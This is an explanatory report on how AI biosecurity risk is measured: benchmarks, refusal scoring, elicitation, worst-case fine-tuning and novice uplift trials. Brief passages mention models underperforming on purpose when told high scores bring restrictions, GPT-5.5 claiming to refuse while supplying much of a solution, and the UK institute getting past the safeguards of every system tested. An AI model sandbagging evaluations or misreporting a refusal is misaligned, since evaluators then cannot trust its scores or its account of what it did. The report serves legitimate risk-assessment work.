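# Measuring what AI models can do versus how users actually use them in biological risk assessment

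## Two quantities that are easily confused

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about biology. Their developers, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, study whether that help could let someone with little training make a biological weapon. There are two main kinds of test. One measures what a model can do by questioning it and scoring its answers. The other measures what people get out of the model by setting them a task, letting only some of them use it, and comparing the results. The two results can differ widely, and much of the argument over AI and biology comes from mistaking one for the other.

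### Why developers and governments test

Few people have the knowledge and laboratory skill to make a biological weapon, and that scarcity is a protection. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from a recent international gathering of expert opinion that better models are lowering the expertise needed for misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international panel, much of the relevant information is already on the internet, but a model lets a novice find it and adapt it to a purpose faster than searching does. The review also gives reasons for doubt, since a novice still needs equipment and regulated materials and must carry out complex procedures.

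Developers have tied release decisions to this question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger *safeguards* (refusals, filters and account checks meant to stop it from giving dangerous help). In 2025 all three released models with added safeguards, based on incomplete evidence. Anthropic, for instance, had not definitively determined that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule it out. With such evidence, a company's decision depends a good deal on how it interprets a test score or a small trial.

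The wording of the thresholds adds to the difficulty. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Anthropic whether its models "significantly help" people deploy such weapons. Both phrases describe a change in what a person can do, but many of the tests involve no such person. The biology tests that *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) picks out from OpenAI's November 2026 documentation include ones in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments, develops computational methods, and works through a simulated laboratory workflow.

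There are practical reasons for this. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, whereas a rigorous trial can take many weeks, according to a co-author of a large laboratory trial writing for the evaluation group METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out during that trial. Researchers who studied real weapons work could also breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they generally give participants harmless tasks that call for similar skills.

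Getting the measurement right matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), forecasters judged that if a future trial found people five times as successful with AI as without it, this would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### The terms

*Capability* means what a model can do on a task when someone prompts and equips it well. *Elicitation* is the work of getting the model to show that capability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Testers can only infer capability from scores under a particular elicitation, and a more skilful tester may get a higher score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups reportedly got some models to perform better on cybersecurity tasks than pre-release tests had found, by adding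 software that gave the models tools and guided them through the task. In some experiments, models have also scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Scores can also overstate capability if the test questions were in the model's training data.

*User proficiency* is how well a person asks a model for help, judges its answers and acts on them. It resembles elicitation, which is what an evaluator does to find out how good the model is. Evaluators usually have time, training and a clear idea of what a good answer looks like, while a novice at a laboratory bench has to do some of the same work without those advantages.

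*Uplift* is how much better people do with a model than similar people do with other resources, usually the internet. If someone gets a correct answer from a chatbot that they would have found in an online textbook ten minutes later, the chatbot has only saved them ten minutes. Trials therefore have a *control arm*, the group that works without the AI model. Keeping that group free of AI has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists sources of contamination that include AI text built into search engines and participants' use of commercial chatbots after hours.

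The word "uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK institute uses it for harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI, where it used the term at all, meant an improvement from one model version to the next, which a study could show without any human participants.

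A *novice* is a participant with little or no laboratory experience, but studies set different limits. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required its biology participants to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but not a degree in the field. A person who had never taken biology could therefore join the first study but not the second. Background knowledge affects how well someone can question a model, so a result for one group may not hold for the other.

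*Wet lab* work is physical laboratory work with liquids, cells and instruments, while *in silico* work is done entirely on a computer. The distinction matters throughout this subject because a person can produce a good written plan and still fail to carry it out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) use "real uplift" only for an improvement in what an untrained person can physically do, and they consider the main barrier to be skill more often than knowledge.

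Part of that skill is *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier it is. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish three kinds: judgment that an expert could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team. They argue that the debate lumps easy skills with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual covers. If they are right, novices' lack of tacit knowledge is too general a reason for reassurance, and a risk assessment has to consider which skills a given task needs. Models may also supply some of the missing know-how, particularly the kind that experts can put into words.

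### Two ways of stating a difference

Trials often express uplift as one of two ratios. One task in the trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates both. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI access and 40 of 64 succeeded without it.

The *risk ratio* divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it. The rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, so participants with AI succeeded about 1.28 times as often. (The name comes from medicine, where the event being counted is usually a bad one.) The *odds ratio* divides the odds of success, meaning successes per failure, in the same way. With AI there were 51 successes and 13 failures, odds of about 3.9. Without it there were 40 successes and 24 failures, odds of about 1.7. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.4. Both ratios describe the same results, but reading 2.4 as "more than twice as likely to succeed" would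 greatly overstate the effect.

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal when success is rare. If 6% of people succeed with AI and 5% succeed without it, the risk ratio is 1.20 and the odds ratio is 1.21. The difference is a problem mainly on tasks that many people complete.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a general measure called the uplift ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. When performance is a success rate, this is the risk ratio. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that AI has created a new ability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This is sensible, but small trials can produce an infinite ratio by chance. If the true success rate without AI is 5%, there is about a 60% chance that nobody in a ten-person control arm succeeds.

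### Four links between a model and a result

Suppose a novice uses a model to complete a laboratory task. For the model's help to end in success, four things have to go right:

1. The user asks a usable question, one with enough in it to allow a correct answer.
2. The model answers correctly.
3. The user recognises the answer as correct and follows it.
4. The user's hands carry it out.

Let *q*, *m*, *f* and *h* stand for the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones went right. The probability of success through the model is then

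P = *q* × *m* × *f* × *h*.

The second link, *m*, is the capability that the user's questions draw out of the model. The first and third links make up user proficiency. The fourth depends on manual skill and much of what people call tacit knowledge. A test of the model alone provides evidence about *m*, usually with well-written questions. A laboratory trial that records only who finished estimates the product of all the links. METR's author accordingly describes such trials as measuring a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it in combination.

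*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, divides the task differently and calls for measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. These are stages of a project, and a user who asks the model for help at any stage depends on the same links.

In the following invented example, case A has a weak model whose users work with it well, while case B has a strong model whose users use little of what it offers. The example combines the two user links, *q* and *f*, into a single number.

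| | User links together | Model link | Hands | Success | Success if the model link rises to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6% | about 23% |
| Case B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 6% | about 7% |

Success is 6% in both cases. If 5% of an internet-only control arm also succeeded, both trials would show a risk ratio of 1.2, which a study with 100 people in each arm could not distinguish from no effect. If everyone instead had a better model that answered 95% of usable questions correctly, success would nearly quadruple in case A but barely change in case B, where the model was already answering well and the failures had other causes.

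The first pair of trials alone would not show which of these forecasts is right, or how much success would rise if users improved. If people in case B learned to work with the model as well as those in case A, their success would rise from 6% to about 19% without a new model. In case A, a comparable training course that raised the user links from 0.80 to 0.95 would raise success only to about 7%.

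Commentators disagreed in this way about a real trial, in which Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completion of their main sequence of tasks. Some blamed *h*, taking the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the obstacle, while others blamed *m*, arguing that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The completion figures alone could not show which group was right.

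Testing the model alone would distinguish the two invented cases, since it scores 25% in A and 80% in B. In both cases, users end up following a correct answer 20% of the time. *Unused capability* is the amount by which the model's score alone exceeds the score of people using it, which is 5 percentage points in case A and 60 in case B. Such gaps occur in practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often did better than novices who had those models to help them.

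### Where the simple product fails

The formula is arithmetically correct because each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. It becomes unreliable when someone changes one probability and holds the rest fixed, as the example did. A better model may also handle poor questions, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models do this better than those of mid-2025. Suppose the user figure in case B consists of 0.5 for asking and 0.5 for following, and the new model can work with vaguer questions, so that *q*, the figure for asking, rises to 0.9. Success then reaches about 13%, nearly double the 7% forecast for case B in the table.

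A more complete answer can be harder to follow. Some participants observed by Romero-Severson and colleagues found the model's responses so detailed that sifting through them slowed the work.

A different problem arises when researchers measure the links on separate groups and multiply the averages. Suppose that the model always answers usable questions correctly and users always follow its answers. Half the users ask usable questions 90% of the time and succeed at the hands-on work 50% of the time. For the other half, both figures are 10%. The averages are 50% and 30%, which multiply to 15%. The true success rate is 23%, because the users who ask usable questions more often are also better at the hands-on work.

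The formula also leaves out second attempts. A failed experiment gives the user something new to ask about, and over several weeks these follow-up questions may matter more than the quality of the first one. The formula also doesn't count people who give up on the model and succeed with a video. The four links are therefore better for identifying what a result leaves unanswered than for calculating a risk.

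### Two errors

The first error is to treat a test score as a measure of uplift. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, which is strong evidence about *m*. But experts had written the questions in technical vocabulary and included the relevant details, so *q* was close to 1. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask or be able to spot a wrong reply. The test also did not measure *f* or *h*.

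In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude from a set of examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Examples can show that a model is able to give certain guidance, which may justify precautions, but they can't show how many users would obtain that guidance on their own, recognise it and carry it out, or how those users would have fared without it.

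A low score can limit how often users succeed through a model's answers. If a well-elicited model answers only 5% of the necessary questions correctly, even when the questions are good, that success rate cannot exceed 5%, however able the user. Developers could therefore rely on benchmarks (sets of standard test questions) for reassurance while models still did worse than experts on them. Models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks, so that reassurance is largely gone, and a high score alone does not measure danger.

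The second error is to read a null trial, one that finds no clear difference between its arms, as proof of low capability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a trial in which novices spent five hours on a written plan, using either the developer's new model, Beam, or a competitor, Kimi K3. Citing the small sample and a significant outlier, the developer concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. But a small sample and an outlier are reasons to call the result inconclusive. Comparing two models also cannot show how much either adds to an internet search. The developer treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several and acknowledged that it left out laboratory skill, but the conclusion about uplift is still stronger than the design supports.

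Even a large, careful trial with a null result is evidence only about particular users working with particular models over a fixed period. In case B, the trial would produce that result with a model that answers four out of five usable questions correctly. A developer who concluded that the model lacked knowledge, and relaxed its safeguards, would be relying on users to keep asking bad questions.

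## Tests of the model alone

Testing a model without users is the cheapest way to learn about *m*, the chance that it answers a usable question correctly. Testers don't have to recruit participants, and they can put the same questions to each new model within days. SecureBio, a non-profit, received OpenAI's newest flagship model on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

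### How a biology benchmark works

A widely used example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published results on some version of it for their leading models of that year. In its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio describes the test as 322 questions, some with images, about practical virology lab work, especially experiments that have gone wrong. The questions cover methods that have medical uses but could also be misused. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material, so the test measures a skill close to weapons work without testing weapons work directly.

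A VCT question can have several correct answers, and the model gets the point only if it selects all of them, so guessing rarely works. On an ordinary question with four options and one right answer, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. If a question has five statements and any of them may be true, there are 31 possible selections, and a random one succeeds about 3% of the time.

All-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates differences in knowledge. If every question had five statements and a test-taker judged each one independently, someone who was right about 74% of the statements would get full marks on 22% of the questions, and someone who was right about 91% would get full marks on 62%. These results are close to the real VCT scores of human experts (21.6%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (about 61%). A model with nearly three times the experts' score might therefore be right about individual statements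 only a quarter more often. The assumptions are crude, but the ratio of two such scores is a poor guide to how much more one test-taker knows. The scoring rule does have a practical justification, since one wrong belief about a failed experiment can waste a week.

Other tests require written answers. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and graders check each answer for points it must include or avoid. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a ten-point scale for written laboratory plans, on which a score below five means the plan lacks an essential component. The institute tried out selected plans in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. It uses other language models as graders and acknowledges that it is still working out how to validate them.

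An *expert baseline* is the score of trained biologists on the same task, usually without AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the scientists who took the VCT answered questions within their own specialities. This makes the comparison demanding, because the model is compared with a different specialist on each topic. SecureBio also reports the share of experts a model outscored, which can depend on very few answers. On World-Class Biology, the only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

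The "experts" in a human baseline may include people who don't do lab work. The UK institute's baseline comes from people with PhDs "or equivalent professionals", and its example of an equivalent is four or more years in biosecurity policy. Some developers don't report a human baseline. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for its VCT result but no human scores, while the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lacked the intervals. Without the human score, a reader could easily mistake 40% on the VCT for a failure, though it is nearly twice what specialists score.

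Published margins of error can also understate the uncertainty in a score. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. A margin that narrow can only reflect variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same questions. A new set of 322 equally difficult questions could easily change the score by two or three points.

### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

In July 2024 the research organisation FutureHouse released 2,457 questions in eight categories. In the announcement, *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) complained that most science tests measured knowledge, and presented the new set as a measure of whether models could do the tasks that research requires. Testers have repeated this complaint about each generation of tests since. In *LifeSciBench*, which presents 750 tasks written by experts, Liu, Ho and colleagues still describe most biology benchmarks as narrow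 and purely knowledge-based.

Within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class specialists on the VCT to scoring comfortably above them. The UK institute has its own set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which experts scored 38%. Relative to that baseline, the best models scored 40% lower in 2022, passed it in early 2024 and scored 60% higher in 2025, or about 61% of the marks. On questions about failed biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, or roughly 83%.

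In April 2026 GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the VCT. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about 61%, three points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly better on questions about particular human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. SecureBio saw no distinct step change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the developer's tests of the model, also found only modest differences from the company's previous model across its biological and chemical tests.

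Once models outscore every available expert on such a test, a few more points add little to a risk assessment. Testers have therefore turned to *agents*, models that use software and work through a task in many steps. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven agents on choosing and operating specialised biological software. The agents managed the first interactions with the software, which could reduce the expertise needed to use it. The study recommends testing next whether agents can design things with the software. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. A version of the model without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases beating the published baselines.

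Other new tests use data from ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, which OpenAI created because it thought images chosen for scientific papers lack the ambiguity of everyday results. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from real experiments, many of them messy, and include photographs of culture plates, microscope images and instrument readings. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. The mistakes were basic. When asked to count bacterial colonies, GPT-6 Astra missed some, counted blank spots as others and gave a total about 12% too high. OpenAI cautioned that the higher score did not make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory.

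For some of the newest tests, nobody yet knows what score would be worrying. Turner quotes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 documentation on the simulated laboratory workflow, a test in which the model had to plan weeks of work on harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no threshold above which a result would indicate concerning uplift.

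### Refusals

Many of these questions resemble requests that a model's safeguards are there to block, so some models decline to answer them. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right, counting refusals as wrong answers gives a raw score of

(1 − *r*) × *a*.

A hypothetical model that refuses 35% of a test's questions and gets 65% of the rest right has a raw score of 42%. Testers can also report a refusal-corrected score, which leaves out the refused questions and is 65% in this case. Neither score shows how the model would do if it answered every question. That result could be anywhere from 42%, if it got all the refused questions wrong, to 77%, if it got them all right.

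The uncertainty can be far larger in practice. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Its raw score, which counts refusals as wrong answers, could not have exceeded 10% and would look like a lack of knowledge. Its corrected score covers only the questions it answered, which are not representative of the test and may be easier than the rest.

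A model can say it refuses and still give an answer. In one set of agent tasks, GPT-5.5 often said that it couldn't help and then offered an "alternative" that contained much of the solution. On one task it announced a refusal in every run and still earned points. The corrected score excludes all such runs, so it omits the evidence they provide of what the model can do.

The best remedy is for the developer to give testers a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's results for that model show that refusal rates are a poor measure of knowledge. On an agent task about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, an early version refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. If refusals had been scored as zero, the model would have appeared to lose the ability completely.

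Anthropic releases one model under two names. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and is open only to vetted users. A biology test of Fable would show what the public can get by asking. A test of Mythos would reveal more about capability, which still matters for the public version because safeguards can fail. The UK institute found a way past the safeguards in every system it had tested by late 2025.

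### Prompts, tools and attempts

Even when a model doesn't refuse any requests, testers try only a few of the ways to prompt it and give it tools. Each score is therefore a lower bound on capability, unless luck or leaked answers raised it.

The UK institute spent two weeks improving one model's instructions and tools to measure the effect of better elicitation in cybersecurity. The model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it could match the old setup's results with about 13% of the computing budget. The institute accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can do. In biology, models with web search could gather the parts for a DNA design task when given general instructions, but they struggled to assemble a complete design.

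How much repeated attempts help depends partly on how easily someone can recognise a correct one. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. A test program can check software in seconds, but checking each candidate in a laboratory may take weeks. One substitute is to choose the most common answer, which works only if that answer is right. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried this on two biology tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and found no improvement.

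The wording of a request can matter even more. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test by the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to the 2024 LAB-Bench, used 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records that existed at the time, but not the laboratory's conclusion or action, and had to choose the next step. The researchers then graded its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision.

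Five agents tried each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the weakest agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, met 18.4%. All five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria. The agents were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, but 21% of those that required choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

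The researchers then picked five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave GPT-6 Astra the tasks again, each with one added sentence. The sentence pointed to evidence the agent already had but didn't give the answer. This time GPT-6 Astra got all five decisions right.

| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two experiments | 20% | 75% |
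| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Selecting candidate gene transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Weighing evidence across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing a sample preparation | 35% | 40% |

In the first task, four of the five agents designed the right experiment but ranked it second. The hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a factor that was merely present.

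These are single runs on five tasks, and the hints came from people who knew the answers. The team had also reworked any task that a model passed too easily, so the 40% is weak evidence of how often agents choose well in general. Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks for partners, so it has a commercial interest in showing a weakness that more tasks might fix. Still, all five agents had failed these decisions before the hints, so five successes in a row are unlikely to be luck.

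Reilly and colleagues conclude that the hints added no biology and only redirected the model's attention. That is a fair description of the model, but knowing where to look is a large part of an expert's skill. A novice is unlikely to be able to write the hint about the sample preparation, which said to judge each measurement by its whole distribution and not just its peak. The advice about causes and bystanders, however, would suit almost any experiment. A developer could add it once to the model's standing instructions, and every user would benefit without knowing it was there. Better products may therefore give novices some of the ability that these tests miss, but only people who know what to ask will get the rest.

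Testers sometimes choose weak elicitation on purpose. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, would come up with new biological threats in response to minimal, open-ended prompts. The prompts were meant to imitate someone without specialist knowledge at an early stage. In the passage that Turner quotes, the experts reported that the model "shows weakness" at this and struggled to combine known concepts in creative ways. This is useful evidence about what vague prompts produce, but it doesn't establish a limit on what the same two experts could have got with detailed ones.

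### Worst-case tests

The most thorough form of elicitation is further training, or *fine-tuning*. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them and developers cannot withdraw them after release. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI had a team (Wallace and colleagues) play the part of a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The team first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then gave it a web browser and trained it on biology problems.

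On one test of long written answers, the original model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the altered version beat the human experts. The altered model improved on such tests partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was better at biology. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training material to address that weakness.

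The team also compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests, lower on the others, and about the same on SecureBio's. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but by small margins, which would probably have been even smaller if the team had given the other models the same training. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

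Such a study comes closer than ordinary prompting to measuring the most a model can do, but its result is still a lower bound. Another team might get further with better data, or later as training methods improve, since the downloaded model stays available. Wallace and colleagues also note that assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice would have. Their result may therefore overstate what a novice could get from gpt-oss alone, though a novice could download a version that someone more skilled had altered.

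Models may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. The UK institute confirmed that they can do this subtly when told to, but when it reported on models up to October 2025, it knew of none that had done so unprompted.

### Why a score can overstate usefulness

Other features of benchmarks make a model look more useful than it would be to a person working in a lab. One is that the questions are worded the way an expert would ask them. The UK institute tried to correct for this with questions that imitate a novice asking for help, using photographs of plates and equipment. Models surpassed the experts on these too in mid-2025, so good results don't depend entirely on technical vocabulary. But the person writing such a question already knows the answer, while a real novice may photograph the wrong thing.

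Most benchmark tasks are also short. Suppose a project needs 20 correct decisions in a row and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If nobody catches the errors, the project has about a 12% chance of success. A person who notices mistakes and tries again will do much better, but success then depends on noticing them, which separate questions don't test.

Answers can leak into training data, and even a private test may contain clues in the wording of its options. SecureBio has kept several of its newer benchmarks private and written a second version of the VCT that is harder to pass by such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts explain little of its result. For one of its new tests, OpenAI avoided leaks by using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published. With so few experiments, one lucky prediction can noticeably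 change the score.

Finally, these tests rarely involve physical work. An exception is AISLE, a chemistry benchmark that DeepTech深科技 describes in the same article. Researchers connected seven models to two automated laboratories. The models proposed recipes, machines mixed and measured them, and the models used the results to decide what to try next. Over 4,079 real experiments, the models did far worse than in simulation. GPT-5.5, for instance, scored 90.74 at optimising recipes in simulation and 16.46 on the real equipment.

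In some runs the researchers secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong amounts. The models got back on target in 12 of 20 such runs. In one of them, Claude retested an old recipe, saw that the result had changed and correctly concluded that something was wrong with the system, but it kept combining data from before and after the change until the final round. The experiments involved colours and acidity, not living cells, and robots did the handling. A novice would also have to work by hand, though a person in the room might spot a faulty instrument sooner.

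### What high and low scores support

A high benchmark score makes it hard to argue that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If specialists usually get the questions wrong, a high score also makes uplift more plausible, because a novice is unlikely to find the answers easily elsewhere. This comparison with specialists is the closest a benchmark comes to a control arm, but it is a poor substitute because an expert answering a test question is in a different position from a novice with internet access and several weeks to work. A high score is a good reason to run a human trial, or to add safeguards while waiting for one.

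A low score puts an upper limit on how often users can succeed through the model's answers only if the testers removed refusals, provided good tools and tried seriously to elicit the model's best performance. The questions must also cover something the user needs and could not get in another way. The limit applies only to the model tested, with the tools available at the time. The best models' scores on the UK institute's biology questions rose from well below the experts' scores to well above them in about three years.

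The remaining low scores are mostly for judgement, such as choosing the next experiment or having an original idea. Anthropic relies partly on such weaknesses when it concludes that Claude Opus 5.5 cannot replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Given the LabBench hints, that conclusion is reasonable for a novice working alone, who would not know what to add to the question, but much weaker for a trained biologist, who might add the missing sentence without thinking of it as a hint.

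## On-screen trials that compare novices, experts and the model alone

In an on-screen trial, participants solve problems or write plans at a computer, some with AI models and some without. They do no laboratory work afterwards. Those with a model have to write their own questions, so the trial covers asking, answering and recognising a good answer, which are three of the four links between a model and a result.

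The trial by Zhang and colleagues, a team led by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, is the most useful one in biology for separating what models can do from what people can do with them. It appeared in February 2026 and compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, and both groups with trained biologists and with the models alone.

### How the biology trial worked

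The trial had 57 participants in two cohorts. Ten people without a STEM background, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered 206 questions from six benchmarks. These included the VCT, LAB-Bench and 18 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Most of the questions had a 90-minute limit. The other 47 people had a STEM background and worked on four longer coding tasks. Three came from ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks designed for AI agents. The fourth, Long-Form Virology, was a six-part design problem, and participants had up to 13 hours to complete it.

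In the model condition, participants could consult several leading 2025 models and compare their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages. Every 30 minutes, participants in both conditions recorded their best guess and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

Each participant alternated between the two conditions, with models for one task and only the internet for the next. Because the same people worked in both arms, a few unusually able participants could not tilt the result towards one of them. But participants could use biology they had learned from a model on the next task without one, which would inflate the control arm's results. People who have just had a model's help may also put less effort into a task without it, which would lower those results. The form that participants completed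 after each control task even included a question about where a model might have helped. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the study a randomised controlled trial, but a fixed alternation is not random assignment.

### What the models added

Novices with models did better than controls on seven of the eight benchmarks. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues put accuracy, after statistical adjustment, at about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, which is a risk ratio of about 3.4.

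The width of the interval matters more than the choice of ratio. If control accuracy is 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with models.

The table gives the average scores from the study's discussion of its results. A dash means the discussion doesn't give that score.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
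| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

All the raw scores with models are higher than the adjusted 17%, probably because the adjusted figure describes a typical question. On a test with many very hard questions and a few easy ones, the average score is higher than the chance of getting a typical question right.

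Four of the benchmarks had expert scores for comparison, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the VCT, people with degrees in subjects like English and film outscored virologists who had no models. The novices' lack of training no longer kept them from answering questions that specialists usually get wrong, but the result doesn't show that they had caught up with experts who use AI.

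On one ABC-Bench task, participants with models made the large gain shown in the table. They also did significantly better on a second task, which was about programming laboratory robots, but nobody in either arm scored any points on the third.

Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark on which access to models made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because everyone received the scientific paper on which the problem was based and had two hours to study it. Models are good at finding such papers, but here the control arm didn't have to look for it. One control participant's notes fit this explanation, describing the documentation as well written and a model as less necessary than on other tasks, which had involved more searching. The control arm did better on three of the six parts and the model arm on one, but with only about 15 people per task, the study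 could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

The comparison with models alone is even less reliable on this task. The models had to find the paper themselves, and two of the four refused most or all of the requests, which lowered the models' average. The instructions for human participants also left out a required element of the final part, so the researchers scored people on seven criteria there and models on ten.

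On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The test had only 18 questions, with one participant listed for each, so these scores are equivalent to five and about four correct answers. Zhang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but one lucky answer could account for it.

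### Following and rejecting a model's answers

*Over-reliance* is following a model's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. In the formula, only under-reliance lowers *f*, the chance that a user recognises and follows a correct answer. Over-reliance has drawbacks that the formula leaves out, such as wasted time and materials.

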